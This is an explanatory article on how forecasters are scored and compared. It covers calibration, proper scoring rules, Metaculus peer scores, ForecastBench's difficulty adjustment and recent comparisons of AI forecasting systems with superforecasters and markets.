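Luck also inflates the measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts, ten in each of ten groups, the observed frequencies will differ by chance from the true probabilities, and her measured error will average about 0.017, almost the same as C's. C used only two probabilities, so luck would explain only about 0.002 of her error. Two forecasters with the same measured error may therefore differ greatly in how well calibrated they are.

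Paleka and colleagues adapt an extreme example of this problem from Eigil Rischel. Suppose one of 100 cardinals will become pope, and forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and her 0.5% forecasts never do, so her calibration looks worse. But because only one cardinal can win, her 10% forecasts could only have come true 0% or 20% of the time, and no outcome would have put that point on the diagonal of a calibration plot. Her Brier score is still better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

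The cardinals are an extreme case of questions that depend on each other. The calculation of 60 forecasts assumes that the questions are independent, but the result of one presidential election can settle dozens of questions about policy. If a forecaster misjudges the election, that one mistake will appear dozens of times in her chart.

Comparing overall scores also requires large samples. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that it takes about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many questions.

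### Overconfidence and its correction

Researchers often describe a forecaster's miscalibration with two numbers instead of ten points on a chart. They convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a straight line:

log-odds of the actual frequency = α × log-odds of the forecast + β.

A calibrated forecaster has α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, her forecasts are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are not extreme enough. A negative β means that she generally overestimates the chance of Yes. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements.

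In that paper's experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly at first, but nearly half of their probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. Their α was about 0.29. With no general bias, this means that cells they judged 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous only about 65% of the time.

The novices then practised while seeing the predictions of an AI classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious. Another saw well-calibrated and therefore more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category. When the novices later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its α rose to about 0.55 and its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Its discrimination improved by only 0.010,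 which was not clearly more than the other groups gained. The group had apparently learned mainly to be less certain, and little about how to tell the cells apart.

**Recalibrating** a forecast makes the same kind of correction after the fact. Anyone who has seen C's record can read her 80% as 60% and her 5% as 10%. This removes her calibration error and leaves her discrimination unchanged, because the questions stay in the same two groups. The correction is only as reliable as the record, and one based on a dozen forecasts may replace a sound probability with a number that is due to chance.

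**Extremising** moves forecasts away from 50%, usually by multiplying their log-odds by a number above 1. It corrects underconfidence, which is a common fault of averages. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that makes an event 70% likely, so their average is 70%. The odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so someone who had seen both would have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Doubling the log-odds of the average gives the same answer. But if both forecasters had read the same newspaper article, 70% would have been right, and extremising would have made the forecast overconfident. How much to extremise therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which is hard to know without a record of their past forecasts.

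### Dawid's coherent forecaster

A forecaster is *coherent* if no combination of bets at her stated odds would guarantee her a loss. Her probabilities must then obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that if a coherent forecaster makes a forecast every day, knowing how all her earlier ones turned out, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

The proof relies on the fact that when the forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, she expects the gap between the outcome and her forecast to average zero, given everything she knows, including her past mistakes. Over a long enough run, the average of such errors approaches zero. The result also applies to any infinite selection of days, such as the days after rain, as long as she decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather.

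A coherent forecaster keeps this certainty whatever her record shows. Suppose each day she names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Over 100 days, the maximum is above it 80 times. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more is below one in a billion. Yet a coherent forecaster, Dawid wrote, "must completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated". She also can't coherently adjust a forecast to correct for her record. She already knew that record when she gave an event a 30% chance, so changing the forecast to 20% because of it would give the event two probabilities on the same information.

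Dawid concluded that something was wrong with the demand for coherence. He thought people should treat their own probabilities like a statistical model, revising or replacing them when they clearly fail, even though doing so is incoherent. He admitted that the revised forecasts might be no better calibrated.

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not this conclusion. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement that does not require forecasts to be accurate. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also pointed out that Dawid's forecaster has to decide in advance how she would respond to every possible future discovery, which no human can do.

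Kadane's second point removes much of the paradox for real forecasters. They never worked out in advance how they would respond to a bad record, so they are not abandoning a complete plan when they recalibrate. His example of the odd-day forecaster also shows that a forecaster's confidence in her own calibration is little evidence of it, since the odd-day forecaster must expect to be calibrated as firmly as anyone else.

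### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration without knowing anything about the subject, whatever happens. A good calibration record therefore does not by itself show insight. Hart, in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), reports that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared as a technical report in 1991 but was not published in a journal until 1998.

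Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose the weather to make the forecaster look bad. If she follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by making it rain whenever she puts the chance of rain below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. To prevent this, she has to choose her forecast partly at random, so that Nature must choose the weather before it knows her forecast.

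*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a method, forecast hedging, that shows how randomness helps. The forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and up to 100%. For each probability, she keeps a tally of the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it implied. If any tally is zero, she uses that probability. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring probabilities, say 40% and 41%, where the lower has had too much rain and the higher too little, because 0% can never have had too little rain and 100% can never have had too much.

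The forecaster picks 40% or 41% at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. If it rains, picking 40% increases the error at 40%, while picking 41% reduces the error at 41%. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With suitable odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel in both cases, so no sequence of weather can make her errors build up. She can do this with only a record of past weather and a random number, without knowing any meteorology.

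Hart's own, more abstract proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that such a method must exist. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including how it randomizes, she could announce the correct probability each day and be calibrated. The theorem says that in a finite game with random strategies, whatever a player can guarantee by responding to her opponent's strategy, she can also guarantee with one strategy chosen in advance. Hart's version guarantees an expected average gap of at most 1/N after N³ forecasts, which is 10 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 5 points after 8,000.

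Hardly anyone on a forecasting platform has made 8,000 forecasts, and question writers aren't trying to defeat the forecasters. The theorem still matters because it shows the limits of calibration as evidence. A good calibration chart shows that a forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies, which she can achieve by adjusting to her track record or repeating base rates. Persistent miscalibration over hundreds of independent questions is more informative, because it suggests that she hasn't learned from her results.

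People can also make a chart look better on purpose. C's main problem was that only 24 of the 40 events she called 80% likely happened. She could add 40 events that she knows are certain to happen and call them 80% likely. Then 64 of 80 would happen, exactly 80%, and that point on her chart would move onto the diagonal. She would gain nothing under the Brier score, because each certain event would carry a penalty of 0.04, while an honest forecast of 100% would carry none.

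Good calibration is harder to achieve without knowledge when it is tested on selected questions. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always says 50%. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but a tester who looks only at days after rain will find that they are miscalibrated, because it never rains on those days. Dawid suggested tests of this kind, though the tester has to think of the right selection.

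### Beating a forecaster by her calibration error

In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. They combine Murphy's uncertainty and discrimination into one quantity, the variation in outcomes that remains among questions with the same forecast. For C this is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15, and her calibration error of 0.0175 makes up the rest of her score. Recalibrating can remove the calibration error, but reducing the remaining variation takes knowledge of the subject.

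Foster and Hart then ask whether someone can remove the calibration error as the forecasts come in. Whenever C says 80%, a rival looks up how often C's earlier 80% forecasts came true and announces that frequency instead. In the long run, the rival's Brier score beats C's by at least C's calibration error, whatever the events are and even if C's habits change. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". The rival needs no knowledge of the subject, so anyone who can read the record of a forecaster with a persistent bias can eventually outscore her. Early on, the rival has few past forecasts to use, and the guarantee doesn't cover which of them will be ahead after a dozen questions.

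This simple rival may be miscalibrated too, and somebody else could then beat it in the same way. Foster and Hart therefore give a second method that uses random choices, as in Foster and Vohra's result, and produces calibrated forecasts. Both methods also work against several forecasters at once.

In their follow-up, *Proper Calibeating*, posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Foster and Hart examine whether these guarantees depend on the Brier score. If a forecaster's calibration error approaches zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every bounded proper scoring rule, a class that excludes the log score. But beating a forecaster under the Brier score doesn't guarantee beating her under other proper rules.

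Two scoring rules can rank perfectly calibrated forecasters differently. Consider 100 questions, half of which resolve Yes. One forecaster always says 20% or 80% and is perfectly calibrated. A second is certain and correct on 38 questions and says 50% on the other 62, half of which resolve Yes, so she is perfectly calibrated too. The second has the better Brier score, 0.155 against 0.160, where lower is better. The first has the better spherical score, 0.825 against 0.818, where higher is better. Since neither has any calibration error, the rankings differ only because the two rules give different weights to each kind of discrimination.

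In Foster and Hart's remedy, the rival groups past questions by both C's forecast and its own, and aims to match the frequency in each group. This stronger method works under every bounded proper rule. The simpler method, which uses only C's record, also works under rules where a small change in the forecast never causes a large change in the score.

The same paper explains why calibration is useful even though it is poor evidence of insight. Suppose a company acts whenever a forecaster gives an event more than a 70% chance. If her forecasts are calibrated, the company couldn't have done better over the long run by consistently treating her 70% as some other number, and the same is true for any other user with bounded gains and losses. A bank that trusted C's 80% forecasts would have taken risks that made sense only if those events happened 80% of the time, but they happened 60% of the time.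 The bank would have avoided that mistake by using A's constant 30%, but would have had to treat all 100 questions alike.

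## Comparing a forecaster with the crowd

A Brier score depends heavily on which questions were asked, so it is easiest to judge against the scores of other forecasters who answered the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, therefore compares two models only on the questions that both answered. Metaculus's peer score also compares forecasters on the same questions, but its baseline score does not.

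### Baseline and peer scores

Both scores rescale the log score so that higher is better. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to the answer that proved right, Metaculus calculates them for a binary question as follows:

- baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)
- peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters)

A forecast of 50% has a baseline score of 0, and certainty in the right answer would earn 100.

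Alex gives an event an 80% chance, Bailey 60% and Cedar 50%, and the event happens. Since log₂ 0.8 is −0.322, Alex's baseline score is 100 × (1 − 0.322) = 67.8. The peer score uses natural logarithms, which are −0.223 for Alex, −0.511 for Bailey and −0.693 for Cedar. The average for Bailey and Cedar is −0.602, which is 0.379 below Alex's value, so Alex's peer score is 100 × 0.379 = 37.9.

| Forecast | Baseline, event happens | Peer, event happens | Baseline, no event | Peer, no event |
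|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, 80% | 67.8 | 37.9 | −132.2 | −80.5 |
| Bailey, 60% | 26.3 | −5.3 | −32.2 | 23.5 |
| Cedar, 50% | 0 | −32.6 | 0 | 57.0 |

Bailey correctly judged the event more likely than not, but got a negative peer score because Alex gave it a higher probability. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. They remain proper because the number subtracted from Alex's score depends only on the others' scores, so it doesn't change which forecast is best for Alex to report.

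A peer score also depends on how good the other forecasts are. If a fourth person had carelessly entered 1%, Alex's peer score would have risen from 38 to 171, and Cedar would have earned 109 for a forecast of 50%.

Metaculus used to compare forecasters with the median forecast instead. Most people scored worse than the median, and Metaculus found that many were demoralised and stayed away from tournaments. Metaculus credits the forecaster Nuño Sempere with the idea of peer scores.

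### What leaderboards reward

Metaculus has one leaderboard for each score. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the baseline leaderboard adds up a user's scores over all questions. The average baseline score on binary questions was 13 as of November 2023, so an ordinary forecaster who answers 1,000 questions can expect about 13,000 points. A much better forecaster who averages 40 points on 200 questions gets 8,000. Metaculus accepts this result because it wanted a score that people could raise through effort, but the top-ranked user doesn't necessarily have the best judgement.

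The peer leaderboard ranks users by an average, and Metaculus tried several versions of it. When it used the plain average, the top users had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, nearly all the top users had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus now divides a user's total peer score by their total **coverage**, and treats total coverage below 30 as 30. Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which the user had a forecast standing. A user who averages 60 points on ten questions, with full coverage of each, therefore gets a ranking score of 20.

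Dividing by coverage also makes scoring fairer to users who join a question late. A user's score is zero until her first forecast, so if she joins halfway through a question and then does as well as usual, she earns half her usual points. If she had earned 20 points on each of 40 questions, joining one more halfway through would lower her plain average to 19.8. Dividing her 810 points by her coverage of 40.5 still gives 20.

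Some distortions remain. A user who averages 20 points and expects 10 on a new question lowers her ranking by answering it, even if her forecast would improve the crowd's. She can also raise her score by choosing questions that attract beginners, since peer scores adjust for a question's difficulty but not for the skill of the other forecasters. Because Metaculus averages scores over time, someone who ignores the news for two weeks loses points to a rival with the same judgement and more free time. Metaculus acknowledges this and has considered a ranking based on each person's forecast at a single early moment.

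Leaderboards can also mislead if they count questions as soon as they resolve. The *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve No after five years. A week later, about five have resolved, all of them Yes, and a forecaster who put 99% on every question looks very accurate. Metaculus avoids this by assigning each question to a fixed ranking period, normally before forecasting begins. Anyone who counts correct predictions of AI milestones before the deadlines for the remaining predictions have passed makes the same mistake.

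### Adjusting for difficulty

Peer scores need rivals who answer the same questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, can't arrange this, because AI systems enter at different times and the superforecasters it uses for comparison answered a single set of questions in July 2024. The benchmark therefore adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the formulas:

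- adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty
- Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

The official ranking applies the second formula to the adjusted scores. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an unadjusted index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100.

For example, one system scores 0.06 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.05, and another scores 0.17 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.20. The average difficulty of the whole pool is 0.10. The first system has a much better raw score, but the second does better after adjusting for difficulty, with a score of 0.07 against 0.11. The first system's index is 66.8 and the second's is 73.5.

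The ranking's accuracy depends on the estimates of question difficulty. Half the questions are "dataset questions" about series such as share prices, and the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how all entrants did. The other half are "market questions" taken from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar sites. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line* that the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. An adjusted score on market questions therefore shows how much better or worse an entrant did than the market. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

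The index is less suitable for comparing results from different dates. Superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their margin over the market were the same. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in the average difficulty of the question pool. The square root also gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate when there are few questions. On a single question, the unadjusted index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, so a forecaster can raise their expected score by giving a more extreme probability than they believe. This incentive nearly vanishes over hundreds of independent questions.

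### How a prize breaks a proper rule

Suppose ten people forecast one question, and the best score wins the whole prize. Nine of them say 70%, and the tenth also believes 70%. If she says 70%, all ten tie and she gets a tenth of the prize. If she says 71%, she wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, which she expects 70% of the time, and her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. Even saying 69% would win 30% of the time, giving her three times the expected share she gets by reporting her true belief. Saying 100% would win as often as saying 71%, so the contest gives her no reason to keep the exaggeration small.

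In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Casey Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed that someone who wants to beat a rival, and not just score well, should typically push her forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. A reader who knows about the competition can correct for the exaggeration, but has to guess how much each person exaggerated.

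In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen argued that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities for a better chance at one of the few prizes, and discouraged them from sharing information. Peer scores also discourage sharing because they add up to zero, so a comment that improves other people's forecasts lowers its author's score.

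Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, first presented in 2018. They replace the prize for the best score with a lottery. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning. That chance rises or falls by 1/n times the difference between her score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score of the other contestants. With Brier scores, the tenth forecaster has a 10% chance of winning if she reports honestly and an expected 9.1% chance if she says 100%, so honesty is again her best strategy.

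However, luck mostly decides a single lottery. Even if the event happens, the person who said 100% wins only 10.9% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also describe a contest with one lottery per question, where the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

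Metaculus uses a simpler compromise. Since March 2024 it has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. Squaring somewhat rewards risk, because an even chance of 0 or 200 points pays twice as much on average as a certain 100. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, and luck does matter less as the number of questions grows. For a forecaster who averages 19 points per question with a standard deviation of 32, luck accounts for about 22% of the expected square after ten questions and 1% after 300.

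### Why the crowd beats most of its members

Averaging forecasts cancels some of their errors. When the event happens, Alex, Bailey and Cedar have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.25, an average of 0.15. Their average forecast is 63.3%, which scores 0.134. The improvement of 0.016 equals the variance of the three forecasts. This holds on every binary question, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score, and the improvement is larger when they disagree more.

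Whichever way a binary question resolves, the median forecast does at least as well as half the individual forecasts. To beat it over a long series of questions, a person has to be closer to the outcome than the median again and again. Most people manage this on some questions but not others, so the median gradually overtakes them. The community prediction on Metaculus has an average peer score of 14.8, and Metaculus reports that it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

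Adding forecasters to a crowd doesn't help if they are much worse than the rest or make the same mistakes. In a Metaculus contest in spring 2026, teams that used the median forecast of the best two to ten AI forecasters did better against a team of professionals than the best AI alone, but larger teams did worse. That summer, a team of the top ten AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, and a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08.

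A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute announcement objected that ForecastBench compares one AI model with the median of many superforecasters, which gives the superforecasters the advantage of a crowd. The objection is fair if the question is whether an AI forecasts better than a person. It matters less to someone choosing between two sources of forecasts. The best AI entrants also now combine several models.

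### Copying

A forecaster can match the crowd's accuracy by copying its forecast. Metaculus limits this by hiding the crowd's forecast at the start of a question, sometimes for weeks in tournaments. Metaculus says that a simple bot that enters 50% during this period scores poorly, which lets the best forecasters build a lead.

Language models also copy the crowd. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the benchmark's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

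A copied forecast is as useful as the original to someone who only needs a probability, but it isn't evidence of skill, and copying only works if other people make their own forecasts. A test of skill should therefore measure how much a forecaster improves on the number she was given. ForecastBench runs its own basic models both with and without the market price, and Dominus found that their typical index was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models made their forecasts worse by departing from it.

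### AI systems against the best people

Early language models were clearly worse forecasters than humans. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that GPT-4 alone did worse than human experts in 2023, but that a combination of twelve models matched a crowd of 925 people a year later. On a 2024 benchmark, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121, and leading models between 0.122 and 0.136.

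AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months ahead. Entrants also earned points for being closest to the answer for longest, which suits a program that can check the news at any hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

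Profits on prediction markets are a more direct test, since copying the price earns nothing. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, multiplying the initial stake by about 55,000. At fair odds, the chance of doing this by luck is at most one in 55,000. That would be strong evidence of skill for a trader chosen in advance, but millions of people use these markets and the press reports on the winners. If enough of them bet as aggressively, a few would make similar gains by luck.

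Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argued that AI could now beat the best human forecasters. Two weeks later, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested whether it could rule out that the leading systems were exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute called these systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

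A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because testing them on too few questions can also produce one. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. At that point, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 0.005 on the adjusted Brier score, but the 95% interval around each score was about seven times as wide as that gap. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

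The human forecasts in the comparison were also two years old. Thirty-nine superforecasters had entered them once, on 21 July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that they had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but research from Tetlock's tournaments supports the claim that teams do better. The age of the forecasts is a weaker objection, because people don't improve as fast as software. A more important problem is that the two sides answered different questions, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. Human forecasters now also use AI for research, which would probably raise their scores.

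The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until it reports the results, claims of parity on ForecastBench rest on the forecasts from 2024.

In August Dominus tested whether anyone on ForecastBench had beaten the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, two entries were significantly better, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, even if none of them had a real advantage.

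Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because others had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard in 2024, but less so for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it topped the same leaderboard on much the same data.

The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. Entrants saw a market price that was ten days old when their forecasts were due, but the test compared their forecasts with the price on the due date. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. On the published index, which makes no allowance for luck, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than copying the older price would have. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

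The Financial Times tested AI against the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and, by Good Judgment's account, found that the AI only matched the market. According to its written reasoning, the AI relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025, when the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but the market's forecast was nearly as good, and one decision isn't enough to tell whether 100% was justified.

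Metaculus runs the cleanest comparison of professional forecasters with AI bots, because both answer the same new questions and neither can copy the other. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Ben Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professionals and 173 bots shared 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Metaculus chose ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't get a bot selected. It then combined each team's forecasts and calculated a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the right answer.

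| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6, judging by the p-value |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, gives the summer figure. The p-value of 0.935 means that the contest found no statistically significant difference between the teams, but the interval is wide enough to allow a lead of several points for either side.

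Individual professionals remain ahead of individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer professionals took the top four places. Part of this lead may come from the rules. The professionals had three days per question and could see each other's forecasts and comments, so each had some of the advantages of a team. The bots had an hour and a half per question and had to work alone.

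## Updating a forecast over time

A question on a forecasting platform can stay open for months or years, and many forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives. The platform then has to score a series of probabilities from each person. The series is also evidence of how well a forecaster weighs news, because some patterns of revision would be very unlikely in someone who does it well.

### Scoring a forecast that changes

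Metaculus averages scores over a question's planned life, so each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands. Suppose a question is open for ten days and resolves Yes at the end. Fay and Gil both start at 40%. Strong evidence for Yes appears at the end of the fourth day, and Fay moves to 80% at once. Gil doesn't look again until the end of the eighth day, when he moves to 95%.

| Forecaster | Days 1–4 | Days 5–8 | Days 9–10 | Average baseline score | Average Brier score |
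|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 40% | 80% | 80% | 27.8 | 0.168 |
| Gil | 40% | 40% | 95% | −7.2 | 0.289 |

If only the last forecast counted, Gil would win, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against 0.04. He loses on the average because his 40% forecast kept counting for four days after new evidence had made it out of date. Someone who had said 80% from the first day would have averaged 67.8 on the baseline score, so averaging also rewards being right early, whether through insight or luck.

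The average remains proper because Metaculus sets each day's weight in advance. Each day is in effect a separate question, and a forecaster does best on each by reporting her current belief. Metaculus chose the method because it wants its forecasts to be accurate in real time, which requires people to revise them. It also calculates "spot" scores, which use only the forecast in place at one set time, normally when the site first reveals the crowd's forecast.

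### Small steps and frequent ones

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues identified which updating habits go with accuracy, using data from 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions about world events. They measured how often each person changed a forecast, how large the average change was, and how often the person re-entered the same number. To avoid judging habits and accuracy on the same questions, they randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

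The average forecaster made only two forecasts per question, and the average change was 20 percentage points. The table divides forecasters at the midpoint of each habit and reports scores on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

| Updating habit | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
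| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The top group beats the bottom one by 0.140, of which 0.119 comes from discrimination. People who more often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

Making small updates and making frequent updates seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They put in no more visible effort than other forecasters but scored higher on tests of reasoning. People who updated often began no better than anyone else but had much better final forecasts. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links, so part of their advantage comes from effort, which time-averaged scoring rewards.

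Forecasters can lose accuracy by shrinking their updates. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each forecaster's final forecasts as if every change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes worsened the scores by up to 4%, while larger ones improved them by about 0.3%. Nearly two thirds of the forecasters would have scored better with larger changes.

A one-hour training course provides the best evidence on whether people can learn better updating habits. The project gave it to about half its forecasters, chosen at random. The trained forecasters were more accurate and made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts, although the course taught base rates and how to combine sources and never recommended small changes. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller changes, with an interval from 9% to 55%. This estimate is less certain than the gain itself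 because they randomly assigned the course but not the size of the changes.

### Why a rational probability has no expected direction

A forecaster who expects her probability for an event to be higher tomorrow, on average, should raise it today. A rational probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

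Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, and a report due tomorrow will move her forecast to either 50% or 10%. If q is the probability that it moves to 50%, then 50q + 10(1 − q) must equal 20, so q is one quarter. If she thought the two results equally likely, her average forecast for tomorrow would be 30%, and she should say 30% now.

This rule applies to the average change, so a forecast can move in one direction far more often than the other, provided the rarer moves are larger. In the example, her probability falls three times out of four. The same thing happens over a longer period with questions that have a deadline. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a coup each month, and a question asks whether one will happen within a year. The right forecast starts at 21.5%, drops to 19.9% after one quiet month and 18.3% after two, and keeps falling unless a coup takes it to 100%. Usually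 there will be no coup, so the forecast will fall every month even if the forecaster makes no mistake.

Forecasts for likely outcomes also tend to drift upwards. In January 2022 the Metaculus crowd gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who believed that figure should have expected the next news to favour him more often than not. If good news would have raised his chance to 63% and bad news would have lowered it to 54%, good news must have been twice as likely as bad. Scott Alexander had found steady trends in forecasts puzzling, and in *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) he credited Gregory Lewis with showing him that rational predictions often move predictably.

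### Testing the amount of movement

Trends are poor evidence of irrationality, so a test of rationality needs another measure. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare the movement in a forecaster's probability with how much she learns, measured by the fall in her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), the same quantity as in Murphy's formula, and is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

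When a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). By the rule above, the average of p′ is p, so this expression averages zero, and the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected movement over the question's whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a forecast that starts at 20%, this is 0.16.

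The forecaster who awaits the report can check this. After the report she is at 10% or 50%, and then she learns the answer.

| Path | Chance | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 10% → 0% | 67.5% | 0.02 |
| 20% → 10% → 100% | 7.5% | 0.82 |
| 20% → 50% → 0% | 12.5% | 0.34 |
| 20% → 50% → 100% | 12.5% | 0.34 |

The four totals average 0.16 when weighted by their probabilities, but the total is only 0.02 two-thirds of the time, so a low total in a single series is not evidence of irrational updating. A very high total can be, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total above 2.69. Reaching that total would take about 30 swings of 30 points.

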